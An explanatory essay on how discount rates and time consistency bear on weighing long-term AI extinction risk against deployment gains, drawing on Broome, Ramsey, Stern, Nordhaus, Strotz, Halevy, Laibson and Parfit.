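# Discounting the Future and Staying Consistent over Time When Weighing Long-Term AI Risks

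## What a discount rate discounts

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. Governments do it when they decide whether to build a road, and economists have argued for decades about how steeply to do it for climate change. The same question arises with advanced AI. Suppose a developer has a system ready that would bring better medicine and higher incomes within a few years, but deploying it carries some chance of human extinction. Delaying deployment for more safety work lowers that chance, but it also postpones the gains, and some people who would have benefited die in the meantime. Most of what extinction would destroy lies much further in the future, in centuries of life for people not yet born. The comparison between deploying now and waiting therefore depends heavily on how much weight those centuries get today.

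The discount factor is the weight that an evaluator gives to something at a date, with the present at 1. If 0.37 units of some good is the most worth giving up now for one unit in a hundred years, the factor at a hundred years is 0.37. The discount rate is the proportion by which the factor falls each year. At a constant rate r, the factor after t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. Economists call this exponential discounting. Rates that look much alike over a decade lead to very different weights over a century:

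| Yearly rate | Weight after 10 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 3% | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.0000003 |
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.007 | under 0.0000000001 |

People have three different reasons for giving later things less weight. Later generations will probably be richer, so an extra hundred pounds will help them less than it would help someone alive now. Humanity may also die out before a future benefit arrives, in which case the benefit reaches nobody. And some people hold that lateness itself matters, so that a good year of life in 2200 counts for less than an equally good year now, even if it is certain to happen and the person living it is no richer. Economists call the yearly discount rate for lateness alone the rate of pure time preference, written here as ρ.

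### Goods and wellbeing

In *Discounting the Future* (1994), the philosopher John Broome argued that economists and philosophers who seem to disagree about discounting are mostly talking about different things. Economists usually discount commodities, such as wine, timber or concrete, while philosophers usually have in mind wellbeing, or how well people's lives go. One can consistently discount timber available next century without discounting the wellbeing of people alive then.

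Broome uses wine as an example of a discounted commodity. With $100 you can buy twenty bottles today at $5 each. If you instead bank the money at 10 per cent and wine costs $5.25 next year, your $110 will buy about twenty-one. A bottle for next year therefore costs about $4.75 in today's money, 5 per cent less than a bottle for today. Broome traces the difference mainly to production. A forest left standing for another year yields more timber, and an economy that invests some of its output can have more later. Because future goods are cheaper, buyers plan to consume more in the future. An extra bottle benefits people less when they already have plenty, so they come to value an extra future bottle less than an extra present one.

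That explanation doesn't require anyone's future wellbeing to count for less. Prices let economists avoid the much harder job of working out how well off every person would be at every time under each policy, and then combining those amounts into an overall value. Broome calls that job the pure method. To combine the amounts, an evaluator has to decide whether to give later wellbeing less weight. With market prices, she can value the timber without making that decision.

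So an economist who discounts timber at 5 per cent may not disagree with a philosopher who refuses to count a great-grandchild's pain for less than her own. An economist who includes ρ in a formula also doesn't necessarily believe that it should be above zero. Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving is the source of the standard rule, called discounting wellbeing "ethically indefensible" but still included a rate for it in some of his calculations.

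Broome does disagree, though, with economists when they apply market rates to things that do just as much good whenever they come. He also points out that the defence of discounting goods depends heavily on growth. If wellbeing should count equally at all dates, the only justification for discounting goods is that extra goods will do less good later, which is plausible only if people will be better off then. People's impatience could keep interest rates positive in a stagnant economy, but it would not show that later goods do less good.

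In a later survey, *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, Broome adds a complication. Prioritarians hold that a gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to someone worse off. If later people have better lives, a prioritarian will value a small improvement in those lives less than the same improvement today, because those people are better off and not because they live later.

### The Ramsey rule

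The Ramsey rule combines growing wealth and pure time preference in one rate for goods. Suppose that everyone alive at time t has the same consumption, c(t), and that u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c. An evaluator adds up wellbeing over time, giving wellbeing at t the weight e^(−ρt). One small extra unit of consumption at t raises wellbeing by u′(c(t)), the slope of u at that level of consumption. One extra unit today raises it by u′(c(0)). The discount factor for consumption is the weighted ratio of the two:

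R(t) = e^(−ρt) × u′(c(t)) / u′(c(0))

Economists usually assume that when consumption rises by 1 per cent, the value of a further unit falls by about η per cent, where η is a constant. That makes u′(c) proportional to c^(−η). If consumption per person grows at a steady rate g, then c(t) = c(0)e^(gt), and the ratio of slopes is e^(−ηgt). Hence:

R(t) = e^(−(ρ + ηg)t), so that r = ρ + ηg

The annual discount rate on goods is the discount for lateness alone, plus the growth rate of consumption multiplied by how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

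The philosopher Hilary Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* explains how a thought experiment by the economist Anthony Atkinson can make η intuitive. Money leaks from a bucket as it is carried from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000, and the reader judges how much can leak out before the transfer stops being an improvement. An answer of 60 per cent implies an η of 1, and an answer of 84 per cent implies an η of 2.

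The best-known use of the rule is in the dispute over Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government. Stern set ρ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1, with growth at 1.3 per cent, which gives 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 per cent. Strictly, his ρ is zero, because the 0.1 stands for a yearly chance that humanity dies out from causes other than climate change. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus objected that Stern's case for immediate deep cuts in emissions depends decisively on the near-zero rate together with the choice of utility function. Nordhaus's own climate model of that year sets ρ at 1.5 per cent and η at 2. With growth of about 2 per cent, that gives 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5 per cent. For Nordhaus's 2008 book, Greaves's table of published rates lists ρ at 1 per cent and a total of 5 per cent.

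Stern's rate gives goods a hundred years from now a weight of 0.25, while a rate of 5 per cent gives them a weight of 0.007, about a thirty-seventh as much. Most of that difference comes from the growth term, which is 1.3 per cent for Stern and 4 per cent for Nordhaus.

### Why the growth term does not fit extinction

The derivation above concerns one small extra unit of consumption for people who will exist in any case and keep getting richer. Extinction removes those people and everything they would have had. Greaves, writing about global climate policy, makes the general point that the discounting rule is an approximation for small changes, suitable for judging a road or a power station. To compare two very different futures, an evaluator has to go back to the sum of wellbeing and calculate it for each.

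Applying the growth term to lives anyway gives odd results. At 2 per cent growth, people a century from now will consume about 7.4 times as much as people do today. With η at 2, an extra pound will do about one fifty-fifth as much good for each of them as for one of us. That doesn't mean their lives are worth one fifty-fifth of ours. If anything, they will live better than we do, so the loss of their lives would be greater. In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Christian Tarsney (2017) similarly argues that the assumptions behind discounting for growth fail for the most important long-term costs of climate change.

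Broome uses the term "constant-wellbeing commodities" for goods that add the same amount of wellbeing whenever they come, and saving a life is plausibly one of them. He points out that this creates a puzzle. Resources that a society invests today will grow, so by waiting a year it could save more lives than it can now. If every life saved counts the same, it should wait, but the same reasoning applies every year, so it will never save anyone. Broome suggests that as societies get better at saving lives, they move on to people with less to gain, such as the very old, until waiting no longer does more good. The puzzle has much less force against work to prevent extinction, because if the catastrophe comes during the wait, nobody is left to spend the larger fund.

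The standard sum also treats the future population as the same size under every policy. Extinction changes that size, so the evaluator needs a view on whether it is a loss when people never come to exist, and the Ramsey rule contains no such view.

Without the growth term, the discount rate for extinction is ρ plus an allowance for the chance that humanity would have ended anyway. That allowance should leave out any risk that the decision itself creates. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, say evaluators should count that risk against the decision, at the full value of the wellbeing lost. Stern and Nordhaus are then much closer, at 0.1 per cent and 1 or 1.5 per cent respectively. A life a century away has a weight of 0.90 at Stern's rate and 0.37 or 0.22 at Nordhaus's.

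Using the wrong rate can reverse a decision, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that humanity would otherwise continue indefinitely at its present size and level of wellbeing. The discounted future is then worth 1/ρ years of present wellbeing, which is 1,000 years at a rate of 0.1 per cent, 100 at 1 per cent and 20 at 5 per cent. Suppose also that further safety work on an AI system lowers the chance of imminent extinction by one percentage point but delays gains, at a loss of half a year's worth of present wellbeing. The work is worth ten years of wellbeing at 0.1 per cent and one year at 1 per cent, so it should go ahead at either rate. An analyst who mistakenly used the full 5 per cent, a rate for goods, would value the work at a fifth of a year and recommend deploying without it.

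### Ethical argument or market behaviour

Stern chose his rate largely on ethical grounds, asking how much later wellbeing ought to count and how much an extra pound is worth to richer people. Nordhaus starts from markets. According to Greaves, he treats the discount rate on goods as the real return on capital, which can in principle be observed, and cites figures that cluster around 6 per cent. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was also sceptical of Stern's low rate, but he thought economists were much less sure than they had supposed about which interest rate to use for the climate.

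Part of the case for market rates is opportunity cost. If capital earns 6 per cent elsewhere, a project that returns 3 per cent leaves future people poorer than they could have been. Greaves replies that this is a reason to prefer one investment to another, whereas the Ramsey rule tests whether a project is better than consuming the money now. In a society that saves too little, a project can pass the Ramsey test and still be worse than some other investment. The opportunity cost argument is even weaker when extinction is at stake, because people who never live can't benefit from the returns. A project that lowers extinction risk should instead be compared with other ways of lowering the same risk.

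The other part is an appeal to democracy. Interest rates reflect what people are willing to give up now to consume more later, and Nordhaus accused Stern of replacing them with his own ethics, "perhaps stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". Broome objects mainly that only living people buy and sell. He imagines a trust that borrows against the earnings of future generations and buys resources on their behalf. The trust would move a great deal of wealth from us to them, and interest rates would then return to about where they started. An ordinary interest rate is therefore no evidence that anyone has taken future people into account. Market rates will also include any impatience the living have about their own futures.

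Some economists accept leaving out people who are not yet born. Stephen Marglin held that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens, while Arthur Pigou thought the government was also a trustee for later generations. Broome leaves that dispute to political theory. He asks which policy has the best results, and he sees no way to answer that without counting future people's wellbeing.

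Market rates have a more basic limitation for decisions about AI, because at best they reveal r, while the weight of future lives depends on ρ. Nordhaus observed that Stern could match a market rate of 4 per cent by raising either ρ to 2.7 per cent or η to 3. (Stern and a colleague, Taylor, replied that with η at 3, it would be beneficial to transfer resources to someone with a fifth as much as the giver even if over 99 per cent were lost on the way.) Greaves notes that the choice makes little difference in climate policy, because only r enters the cost-benefit calculation. But a life a century away has a weight of 0.07 with the higher ρ and 0.90 with the higher η. Choosing between them requires a separate estimate of η, and the estimates that Greaves collects from tax schedules, insurance and questionnaires range from about 1.3 to 4. With r at 4 per cent and growth at 1.3 per cent, those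 estimates imply values of ρ from 2.3 per cent to below zero.

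## When discounted preferences stay consistent as time passes

A developer or regulator that decides to hold back an AI system has to keep making that decision for as long as the delay lasts. Its preference between releasing the system and holding it back can change during that time even if it learns nothing new. Economists call an evaluator time consistent if, without new information, the plan she judges best today is still the one she judges best when the time comes to act. Whether she is consistent depends on how her discount factor changes with the time until an outcome.

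Suppose deploying a system on a certain date brings a gain of 100 units of wellbeing, while delaying it five years for more safety work brings a gain of 150 at the end of the delay. The evaluator gives wellbeing t years from now a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2t), so wellbeing in five years counts half as much as wellbeing now, and wellbeing in ten years counts a third as much.

| Years until the first date | Value now of deploying (100) | Value now of waiting (150) | She prefers to |
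|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.0 | 25.0 | wait |
| 10 | 33.3 | 37.5 | wait |
| 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | either |
| 2 | 71.4 | 62.5 | deploy |
| 0 | 100.0 | 75.0 | deploy |

While the first date is more than five years away, she plans to wait, but once it is closer than that, she prefers to deploy. The gains stay the same size and five years apart, and she learns nothing new about the system.

Her weights fall at a yearly rate of 0.2/(1 + 0.2t), which is 20 per cent for the immediate future, 10 per cent at five years and 4 per cent at twenty. Economists use the term hyperbolic discounting for a rate that is high for short delays and lower for long ones. Going from 100 to 150 in five years is growth of about 8.1 per cent a year, so she prefers to wait if her average rate over those five years is below 8.1 per cent. That average is low when the two dates are far off and rises as they approach.

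At a constant rate of 5 per cent a year, she would never switch. Five years of delay would always cut a gain's weight by 22 per cent. On the first date, the later gain would therefore be worth 117 to her and the earlier one 100, and she would also prefer the later gain at any earlier date.

### Why only a constant rate works

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when someone who keeps reconsidering a plan will stick to it. He imagined a person spreading a fixed stock of consumption over a period, with no uncertainty. At the present date τ, the person weights the utility of consumption at date t by λ(t − τ), with λ(0) = 1, so the weight depends only on how far away t is. Strotz proved that the plan survives every reconsideration only if λ falls at a constant rate, which he called the "harmony case". According to the HET Website's *Varying Time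 Preference*, Ramsey had already argued in 1928 that a person who discounts her own future utility must do so at a constant rate or change her plans later.

The reason takes two lines to show. Let s and s + k be two future dates.

1. Seen from τ, the later date has λ(s + k − τ)/λ(s − τ) times the weight of the earlier one. If plans are to survive, this ratio must stay the same as τ moves towards s, so λ(d + k)/λ(d) must be the same at every delay d.
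2. At d = 0 the ratio equals λ(k), so λ(d + k) = λ(d) × λ(k), and the only continuous functions that satisfy this are exponentials, e^(−ρd).

With the hyperbolic weights above, a gain that comes five years after another has half the earlier gain's weight if the earlier gain is immediate, and three-quarters if it is ten years away. At a constant discount rate of 5 per cent, the ratio is always 0.78. Strotz showed that the result holds beyond his simple saving problem, even when utility depends on past and future consumption in complicated ways, as long as the present date enters the calculation only through λ.

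Inconsistent preferences can leave the evaluator worse off by any standard. Suppose deployment is scheduled for ten years from now. The hyperbolic evaluator would pay up to 4.2 units today to switch to the later, safer deployment. When the original date arrives, she would pay up to 25 units to switch back. She would then have the schedule she started with and would have lost both payments.

A planner can move from waiting to deploying and still have consistent preferences. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) analyses a reward that grows by the same amount every year while the person collecting it discounts at a constant rate. The reward's percentage growth falls over time, and the best time to collect is when it reaches the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that is year 20. A planner will choose year 20 whether she does the calculation in year 5 or year 15, so she stops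 waiting when she intended to. If she instead gave a reward t years away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2t), her plan would change. In year 4 she would want to wait for ever, because each further year would still raise the value of the reward to her. By year 6 she would want to collect at once.

### Weights that belong to calendar dates

Strotz's proof assumes that weights depend on delay. He contrasted this with weights that depend on the date itself, using the example of a glass of champagne next 26 September. Someone may give the champagne a certain weight because the day is some months away, or because it is his birthday. The weight will probably rise as the day approaches if it depends on the delay, but it will stay the same if only the birthday matters.

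Weights fixed to calendar dates can follow any pattern without causing inconsistency. An evaluator could give 2036 a weight of 0.3, 2037 a weight of 0.9 and 2038 a weight of 0.1. These weights would be hard to justify, but the ratio between any two of those years would be the same whenever she compared them, and so would her ranking of plans. She could even keep the hyperbolic weights from the example if she always counted t from 2026. In 2036 she would still give that year a weight of one-third and 2041 a weight of one-quarter, so she would still prefer the 150. But she would have to explain why 2026 deserves special treatment, especially to people living in 2036. A constant rate avoids this problem because it gives the same ratios whether she counts from today or from a fixed year.

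The distinction matters for the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + ηg, in which a falling discount rate on goods need not make anyone inconsistent. Suppose consumption per person will grow by 2 per cent a year until 2100 and by 1 per cent after that. With ρ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1, r is 2.1 per cent until 2100 and 1.1 per cent afterwards. For an analyst in 2026, the rate falls with distance into the future, much as it does under hyperbolic discounting. But the fall comes in 2100 regardless of when the analysis is done, so it gives no reason to change plans later. If r falls because ρ is lower for longer delays, the date of the fall moves later as time passes, and plans change.

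### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Most experiments on impatience ask people on a single day to choose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. Many people prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, yet prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. Researchers have often concluded that such people are time inconsistent. In *Time Consistency* (2015), the economist Yoram Halevy showed that this conclusion needs a further assumption, and he distinguished three properties that are easy to confuse.

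A person's preferences on a given day are stationary if delaying two gains by the same number of years never changes which one she prefers. Time invariance means that she ranks gains at given delays the same way whenever she considers them. If today she prefers 150 in fifteen years to 100 in ten, next year she will prefer 150 fifteen years from then to 100 ten years from then. Time consistency means that she ranks gains on two given calendar dates the same way whenever she considers them.

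Any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose that in 2026 she prefers 150 in 2041 to 100 in 2036.

- With stationarity and time invariance, she is time consistent. In 2036, by invariance, she prefers 150 in 2051 to 100 in 2046, because the delays are again fifteen and ten years. By stationarity she has the same preference if both gains come ten years sooner. So in 2036 she still prefers 150 in 2041 to 100 in 2036.
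- With time invariance and time consistency, she is stationary. By consistency, in 2036 she still prefers 150 five years later to 100 at once. By invariance she has that preference about immediate and five-year gains in 2026 too. Her ranking in 2026 is therefore the same for the near pair and the distant pair.
- With stationarity and time consistency, she is time invariant. By stationarity, in 2026 she also prefers 150 in 2051 to 100 in 2046. By consistency she still does in 2036, when those gains are fifteen and ten years away.

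Having only one of the properties is not enough, as four different evaluators show:

| How she discounts | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent at every delay, always | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/(1 + 0.2t), counting t from the day she judges | no | yes | no |
| 1/(1 + 0.2t), always counting t from 2026 | no | no | yes |
| 5 per cent at every delay until 2036, then 10 per cent | yes | no | no |

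The evaluator in the last row would pass any test researchers gave her on a single day. Before 2036 she plans to wait for the 150, but after the change she values it at only 91 on the first date, so she takes the 100.

Economists have long used stationarity as an axiom. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, proved that stationarity and other postulates, such as continuity, imply impatience for at least some broad classes of consumption plans. His version of the axiom applies to whole streams of income. As *Choquet expected utility across time* (2019) explains it, someone indifferent between two streams must remain indifferent if both start one period later and the same income fills the first period of each.

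Strotz's result and the axioms that followed it led many economists to treat a constant rate as the rational way to discount. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* challenges part of that reasoning. Someone whose preferences are not stationary has different preferences about near and distant choices on the same day, but she has not reversed either of them. If she says she would wait an extra week a year from now, and then does wait when the time comes, nobody can exploit her. Her preferences become inconsistent over time only if they are also time invariant.

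Rational preferences may not have to be stationary or time invariant. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but doesn't want one every day. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she wants wine today. She also knows that she will have wine in nine days, so she would rather have none the day after that. Her preferences aren't stationary, but when that day comes she will still prefer to have none. They aren't time invariant either, because whether she wants wine "today" depends on what she drank the day before. Schwarz argues that Halevy's definitions leave out this kind of context and so assume, despite Halevy's denial, that the value of a good at one time is independent of what comes before and after. The objection matters for AI if the value of a safety improvement depends on which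 systems are already in use. An evaluator should then compare whole histories, and she can change her mind about a single improvement without changing her ranking of the histories.

### What people do in experiments

Halevy had to ask the same people twice to test for all three properties. His subjects were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and between $100 in four weeks and the same range of amounts in five weeks. Four weeks later, they chose again between $100 immediately and a payment the following week. Other questions used $10 instead of $100. Halevy analysed the answers of 117 students. He then ran a version with a five-week gap, in which the students didn't know beforehand that they would choose again, and analysed the answers of 59 students.

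At the $100 stakes, 48 per cent of the students in the main experiment and 42 per cent in the other version were exactly consistent. Counting a difference of $1 between the two occasions as consistent raises the shares to 60 and 56 per cent. Most of the inconsistent students did not fit the standard account of hyperbolic discounting, in which preferences are time invariant and people are more impatient when the sooner payment is immediate. Only 3 of the 117 students in the main experiment and 5 of the 59 in the other version fitted it exactly. Of the 61 inconsistent students in the main experiment, 25 had made stationary choices on the first day, so the usual single test would have missed their inconsistency. Another 15 students had non-stationary preferences but were consistent, and the usual test would have wrongly counted them as inconsistent.

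Halevy suggests two explanations that don't involve a taste for immediacy. A student who doubts that the experimenter will pay in four weeks may want cash now, but be happy to wait another week once the four weeks have passed and the money is there. Uncertainty about the chance of extinction can produce a falling discount rate in a similar way. Other students may have been short of money on one of the two days. Of the 25 who took every immediate payment on at least one occasion, only 4 made time-invariant choices.

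These results concern small sums over a week or so, and other experiments have found different results. In the studies that Halevy reviews, the share of people who become more patient about more distant choices ranges from 17 to 54 per cent. Some researchers also argue that experiments should use something people consume or experience directly instead of money, which can be saved or borrowed against. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found inconsistency in decisions about effort but not about money, though Halevy thinks the design of their experiment may explain the difference.

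*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites Matousek and colleagues' (2022) meta-analysis of experiments, which puts adults' mean discount rate at about 33 per cent a year. People were more impatient about health than about money, but the estimates are very uncertain and depend heavily on context. Macroeconomic models typically use a rate of around 5 per cent. The paper also cites Imai and colleagues (2021) for the view that a hyperbolic curve probably describes discounting better than an exponential one.

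At 33 per cent, the safety gain of 150 in the invented case would be worth less than 40 on the first date, so the evaluator would deploy. But using that figure as ρ would be a mistake. In the experiments, people trade off payments or health for themselves, and their answers can reflect distrust, lack of cash or the chance of dying first. Even if someone really does care less about her own later wellbeing, that doesn't show how much other people's wellbeing should count.

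Designers give some AI systems a discount rate. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, and designers usually multiply reward by a constant factor below one for each step of delay. Tannira and Bettencourt describe this factor as mostly a setting chosen for computational convenience. It satisfies Strotz's condition, but it is part of the training calculation, and knowing it would not be enough to predict how a language model trained this way would choose between a benefit next year and a larger one in ten years.

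### Planners who expect to change their minds

Much of the economics of inconsistent planning uses simpler weights than the hyperbolic curve. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson gives the present a weight of 1 and later periods weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, where β lies between 0 and 1. He calls this quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The factor δ applies an ordinary constant discount rate, while β reduces the weight of every later period by the same proportion. Laibson took the weights from a 1968 model by Phelps and Pollak of how each generation cares about its descendants, and applied them to one person's conflicts with her later self.

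One of Laibson's graphs uses a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.99. If the periods are years, the evaluator discounts by only 1 per cent between any two neighbouring future years, but by about 41 per cent between this year and next. In the invented case, she plans to wait while both dates are still in the future, because β reduces both gains equally. When the first date arrives, β applies only to the later gain, which is then worth 86 against 100 for the earlier one, so she deploys.

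Economists call a planner naive if she expects to keep to her present plan, and sophisticated if she foresees that she won't. Without some way of binding herself, this foresight can make things worse. Suppose that the evaluator can deploy today for a gain of 100, in five years for 150, or in ten years for 225. With the same β and δ, these are worth 100, 86 and 122 to her today. If she is naive, she decides to wait ten years. After five years, however, deploying is worth 150 and waiting is worth 128, so she deploys then. If she is sophisticated, she knows from the start that she would deploy after five years. She therefore compares 100 today with a gain in five years that is worth 86 to her now, and deploys today, without the five years of safety work that the naive planner would have done.

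If she could have bound herself, she would have held out for the 225, and she would have given up as much as 22 units today for the ability to do it. Strotz called binding oneself this way precommitment. His examples include savings clubs with poor rates of return and his own decision to take his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, which meant forgoing interest. Someone who can't bind herself has to use what he called consistent planning, which means ruling out every plan she won't carry through and choosing the best of the rest. He called people who don't notice the problem "spendthrifts".

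Laibson models a consumer as a series of selves, each in control for one period and anticipating what the later ones will do. The consumer can put money into an asset that takes one period to sell, which stops the next self from spending it on impulse. Pensions and houses restrict spending in a similar way. Laibson calculated that over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets held by American households at the end of 1994 was hard to turn into cash. In his model, financial innovations that make assets easier to sell can leave people worse off, because they remove a means of self-control.

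A promise to oneself is much weaker. Laibson points out that a person who signs a contract forcing herself to save can renegotiate it later, and that American courts generally won't enforce a penalty that exceeds the other party's loss. A developer that promises to delay deployment is in much the same position if it can rewrite the promise when the date comes. To bind itself, it needs an outside party with the power to enforce the delay and a reason to do so.

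Strotz thought people didn't bind themselves more often because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they are also willing to give something up to keep their options open. A developer that had irrevocably committed itself to a ten-year delay could not respond to evidence that the system was safer than it had thought, or that people were dying for lack of it. Deploying early in response to such evidence would not be time inconsistent, because the evaluator would have learned something. It is difficult to design a commitment that allows changes of plan because of new evidence but not because of impatience, since the people who judge which reason applies may themselves be impatient.

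### What consistency leaves open

An evaluator who discovers that her preferences reverse has good reason to change them, but she still needs to know which of her two rankings to keep. Strotz trusted people to judge between dates as long as none of the dates was close, and he would have let them bind themselves if the commitment started a couple of years later. In the invented case, this favours the ranking she holds from a distance, so she should wait. But Strotz offered this as a practical suggestion. He compared a person over time to a succession of different individuals, and thought that respecting a person's own choices gave no answer when those individuals disagreed.

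Any constant discount rate would make her consistent. She will always prefer to wait if the rate is below 8.1 per cent, and to deploy if it is above. At 20 per cent, the safety gain of 150 is worth 55 on the first date. Years in advance, she would decide to deploy, and she would still agree with the decision when the day came, so nobody could make money from her changing her mind.

Yet at 20 per cent a year, wellbeing twenty-five years from now has a weight of 0.0067. If she uses that rate as ρ, she values sparing a thousand people a painful illness in twenty-five years about as much as sparing seven people the same illness today, though most of the thousand may already be alive. Consistency doesn't justify that judgment, and someone who gives all thousand the same weight as people today is just as consistent, because zero is also a constant rate. Ramsey's objection to discounting wellbeing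 at all therefore needs a separate argument.

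## The case that a person's date should not matter

Ramsey (1928) wrote that discounting later wellbeing "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". He may not always have thought so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* quotes an earlier after-dinner talk in which he applied perspective to time as well as to space. He told his friends that everything will die one day, but that the present value of this at compound interest is "almost nothing". Nobody can tell whether he had changed his mind by 1928 or was just more careful in print.

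Critics of discounting argue that it is wrong by appealing to impartiality, the idea that each person's wellbeing counts for as much as anyone else's. They need this argument because weak imagination might explain why people discount without showing that they are wrong to do so.

### Impartiality

Greaves gives the example of curing a headache. If the patient's psychology, her circumstances and what she deserves stay the same, it is hard to see why the value of the cure should depend on what year it is. Greaves lists Henry Sidgwick and Arthur Pigou, along with Ramsey, among the writers who took impartiality as an axiom. Broome uses Sidgwick's phrase "the point of view of the universe" for a theory of value that doesn't depend on anyone's particular standpoint, including their position in time.

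Some non-utilitarians also hold this view. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, lists John Rawls among the many philosophers who reject discounting for time. He also quotes Simon Caney, who argues that governments shouldn't treat people worse for being born later, because that is as arbitrary a reason as their race, gender or class.

Broome, who agrees that a person's date should not matter, admits that supporters of this argument treat impartiality as the default and rarely say much to justify it. A defender of discounting can reject Caney's comparison because race is a property of a person, while nearness in time is a relation between the person acting and the person affected. Many people think that some relations, such as parenthood, affect what we owe each other.

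Lloyd defends discounting with a thought experiment about someone trapped for life in a bunker with two missiles, only one of which she can disarm. The smaller will kill all 5,000 people in one town in five days, and the larger will kill all 6,000 people in another town in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd has asked think she should disarm the smaller one. This evidence is informal and doesn't support a high discount rate, since any constant rate above about 0.26 per cent a year gives the same answer.

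Surveys don't settle what people think either. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64 per cent of respondents said that a death from pollution in a hundred years was as bad as one next year. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save a century from now to be as good as saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a rate of about 1.2 per cent. Frederick suspected that respondents took the question to imply that future lives should count for less, and that some doubted whether the distant lives would be saved. Lloyd points out that the two answers are compatible, because people can think two deaths equally bad and still think they have a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. His own claim is about duties, so someone could accept it and still set ρ at zero when judging how good an outcome is.

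Critics could try to explain away the answers in the bunker case as Ramsey did, by blaming weak imagination. Pigou similarly attributed people's impatience about their own futures to a faulty "telescopic faculty", and Lloyd cites experiments in which people imagined future pleasures and pains as less intense than present ones. But Lloyd doubts that this explains how people think about strangers. The two towns can be as alike as the reader wants, and 6,000 strangers in seventy years are not obviously harder to picture than 5,000 strangers today. He also cites a survey by Jacobs and Matthews in which people who were more impatient about their own affairs were less inclined to discount in public policy. If weak imagination caused both kinds of discounting, one would expect them to go together.

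### Parfit on the reasons for discounting

Besides appealing to impartiality, Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, examined six arguments for discounting the wellbeing of future people, when economists commonly used rates of 5 or 10 per cent. He thought several of them gave good reasons for caring less about some future effects, but none of those reasons was that the effects come later.

**Democracy.** Some writers argue that if most voters care less about the further future, a democratic government should too. Parfit replies that this argument concerns whether a government may overrule its voters, not whether the voters are right. If a majority wanted an aggressive war and cared nothing about the foreigners it would kill, that wouldn't show that they were right not to care. Voters who accept later burdens for themselves may at worst be acting irrationally, but most policies also affect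 children, people not yet born and the minority who voted against them.

Predictions about the distant future are often less reliable, which is a good reason to give them less weight. This is discounting for improbability rather than for time, and probability doesn't fall by a fixed percentage each year. Some predictions, such as that a buried container will have leaked, become more likely the further ahead one looks.

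Parfit's example is nuclear waste. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, he says, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (It actually takes about 415 years at that rate for the weight to fall by a factor of a billion.) Someone might reasonably think the later deaths are a billion times less likely, because people may have found a cure for radiation sickness by then. But Parfit finds it outrageous to claim that, if the billion people do die, their deaths matter less than one death next year.

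*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends discounting wellbeing against this objection by arguing that evaluators should allow for outcomes that don't depend on their models. The rates it supports tend to be lower than those economists infer from people's behaviour. Parfit could accept such an allowance, though, because it is still a discount for probability.

**Opportunity cost.** Money received earlier can earn a return. Parfit considers a policy that may cause genetic deformities, in a society that pays a fixed sum to each affected child. If a tenth of that sum, invested today, would grow to the full amount in twenty years, then compensation for a deformity in twenty years costs a tenth as much now. That doesn't mean the deformity matters a tenth as much. If the society will never pay, perhaps because nobody can tell which deformities the policy caused, the lower cost of compensation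 is irrelevant, but an analyst who has already built it into a discount rate may not notice. Other benefits, such as the enjoyment of countryside that a new airport would destroy, can't be reinvested at all.

Parfit thinks there are two good reasons to give less weight to gains for richer people, namely that extra money is worth less to them and that the worse off should have priority. Neither reason applies to successors who turn out to be no better off than we are.

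**Excessive sacrifice.** One argument for a discount rate is that, without it, small benefits that last for ever could justify almost any sacrifice today. Parfit thinks that people who worry about this really believe there is a limit to what one generation can be required to give up, and that they should say so. If they also want benefits to be shared fairly between generations, they should add a principle of fairness instead of giving later benefits less weight, a point he credits to Rawls. Parfit tests the discount rate with a choice between preventing a minor catastrophe soon and a major one later. Both options require the same sacrifice from us, yet discounting can still favour preventing the minor one.

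Parents may put their own children first, so perhaps each generation may favour its immediate successors. Parfit replies that a discount based on kinship should level off above zero, because we owe something even to strangers, whereas a constant yearly discount rate keeps reducing the weight given to future people towards zero. He also thinks a kinship discount shouldn't apply to grave harms. For example, if American nuclear tests would kill several people, the government may not move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that foreigners die instead. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, argues that neither reply gives a convincing case against discounting.

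Parfit concludes that a discount rate is at most a crude rule of thumb for all these considerations, and that it would be better to state each one separately. Distance in space also correlates with things that matter morally, since our families and fellow citizens mostly live closer to us than foreigners do, but nobody proposes to discount harms by some percentage per yard.

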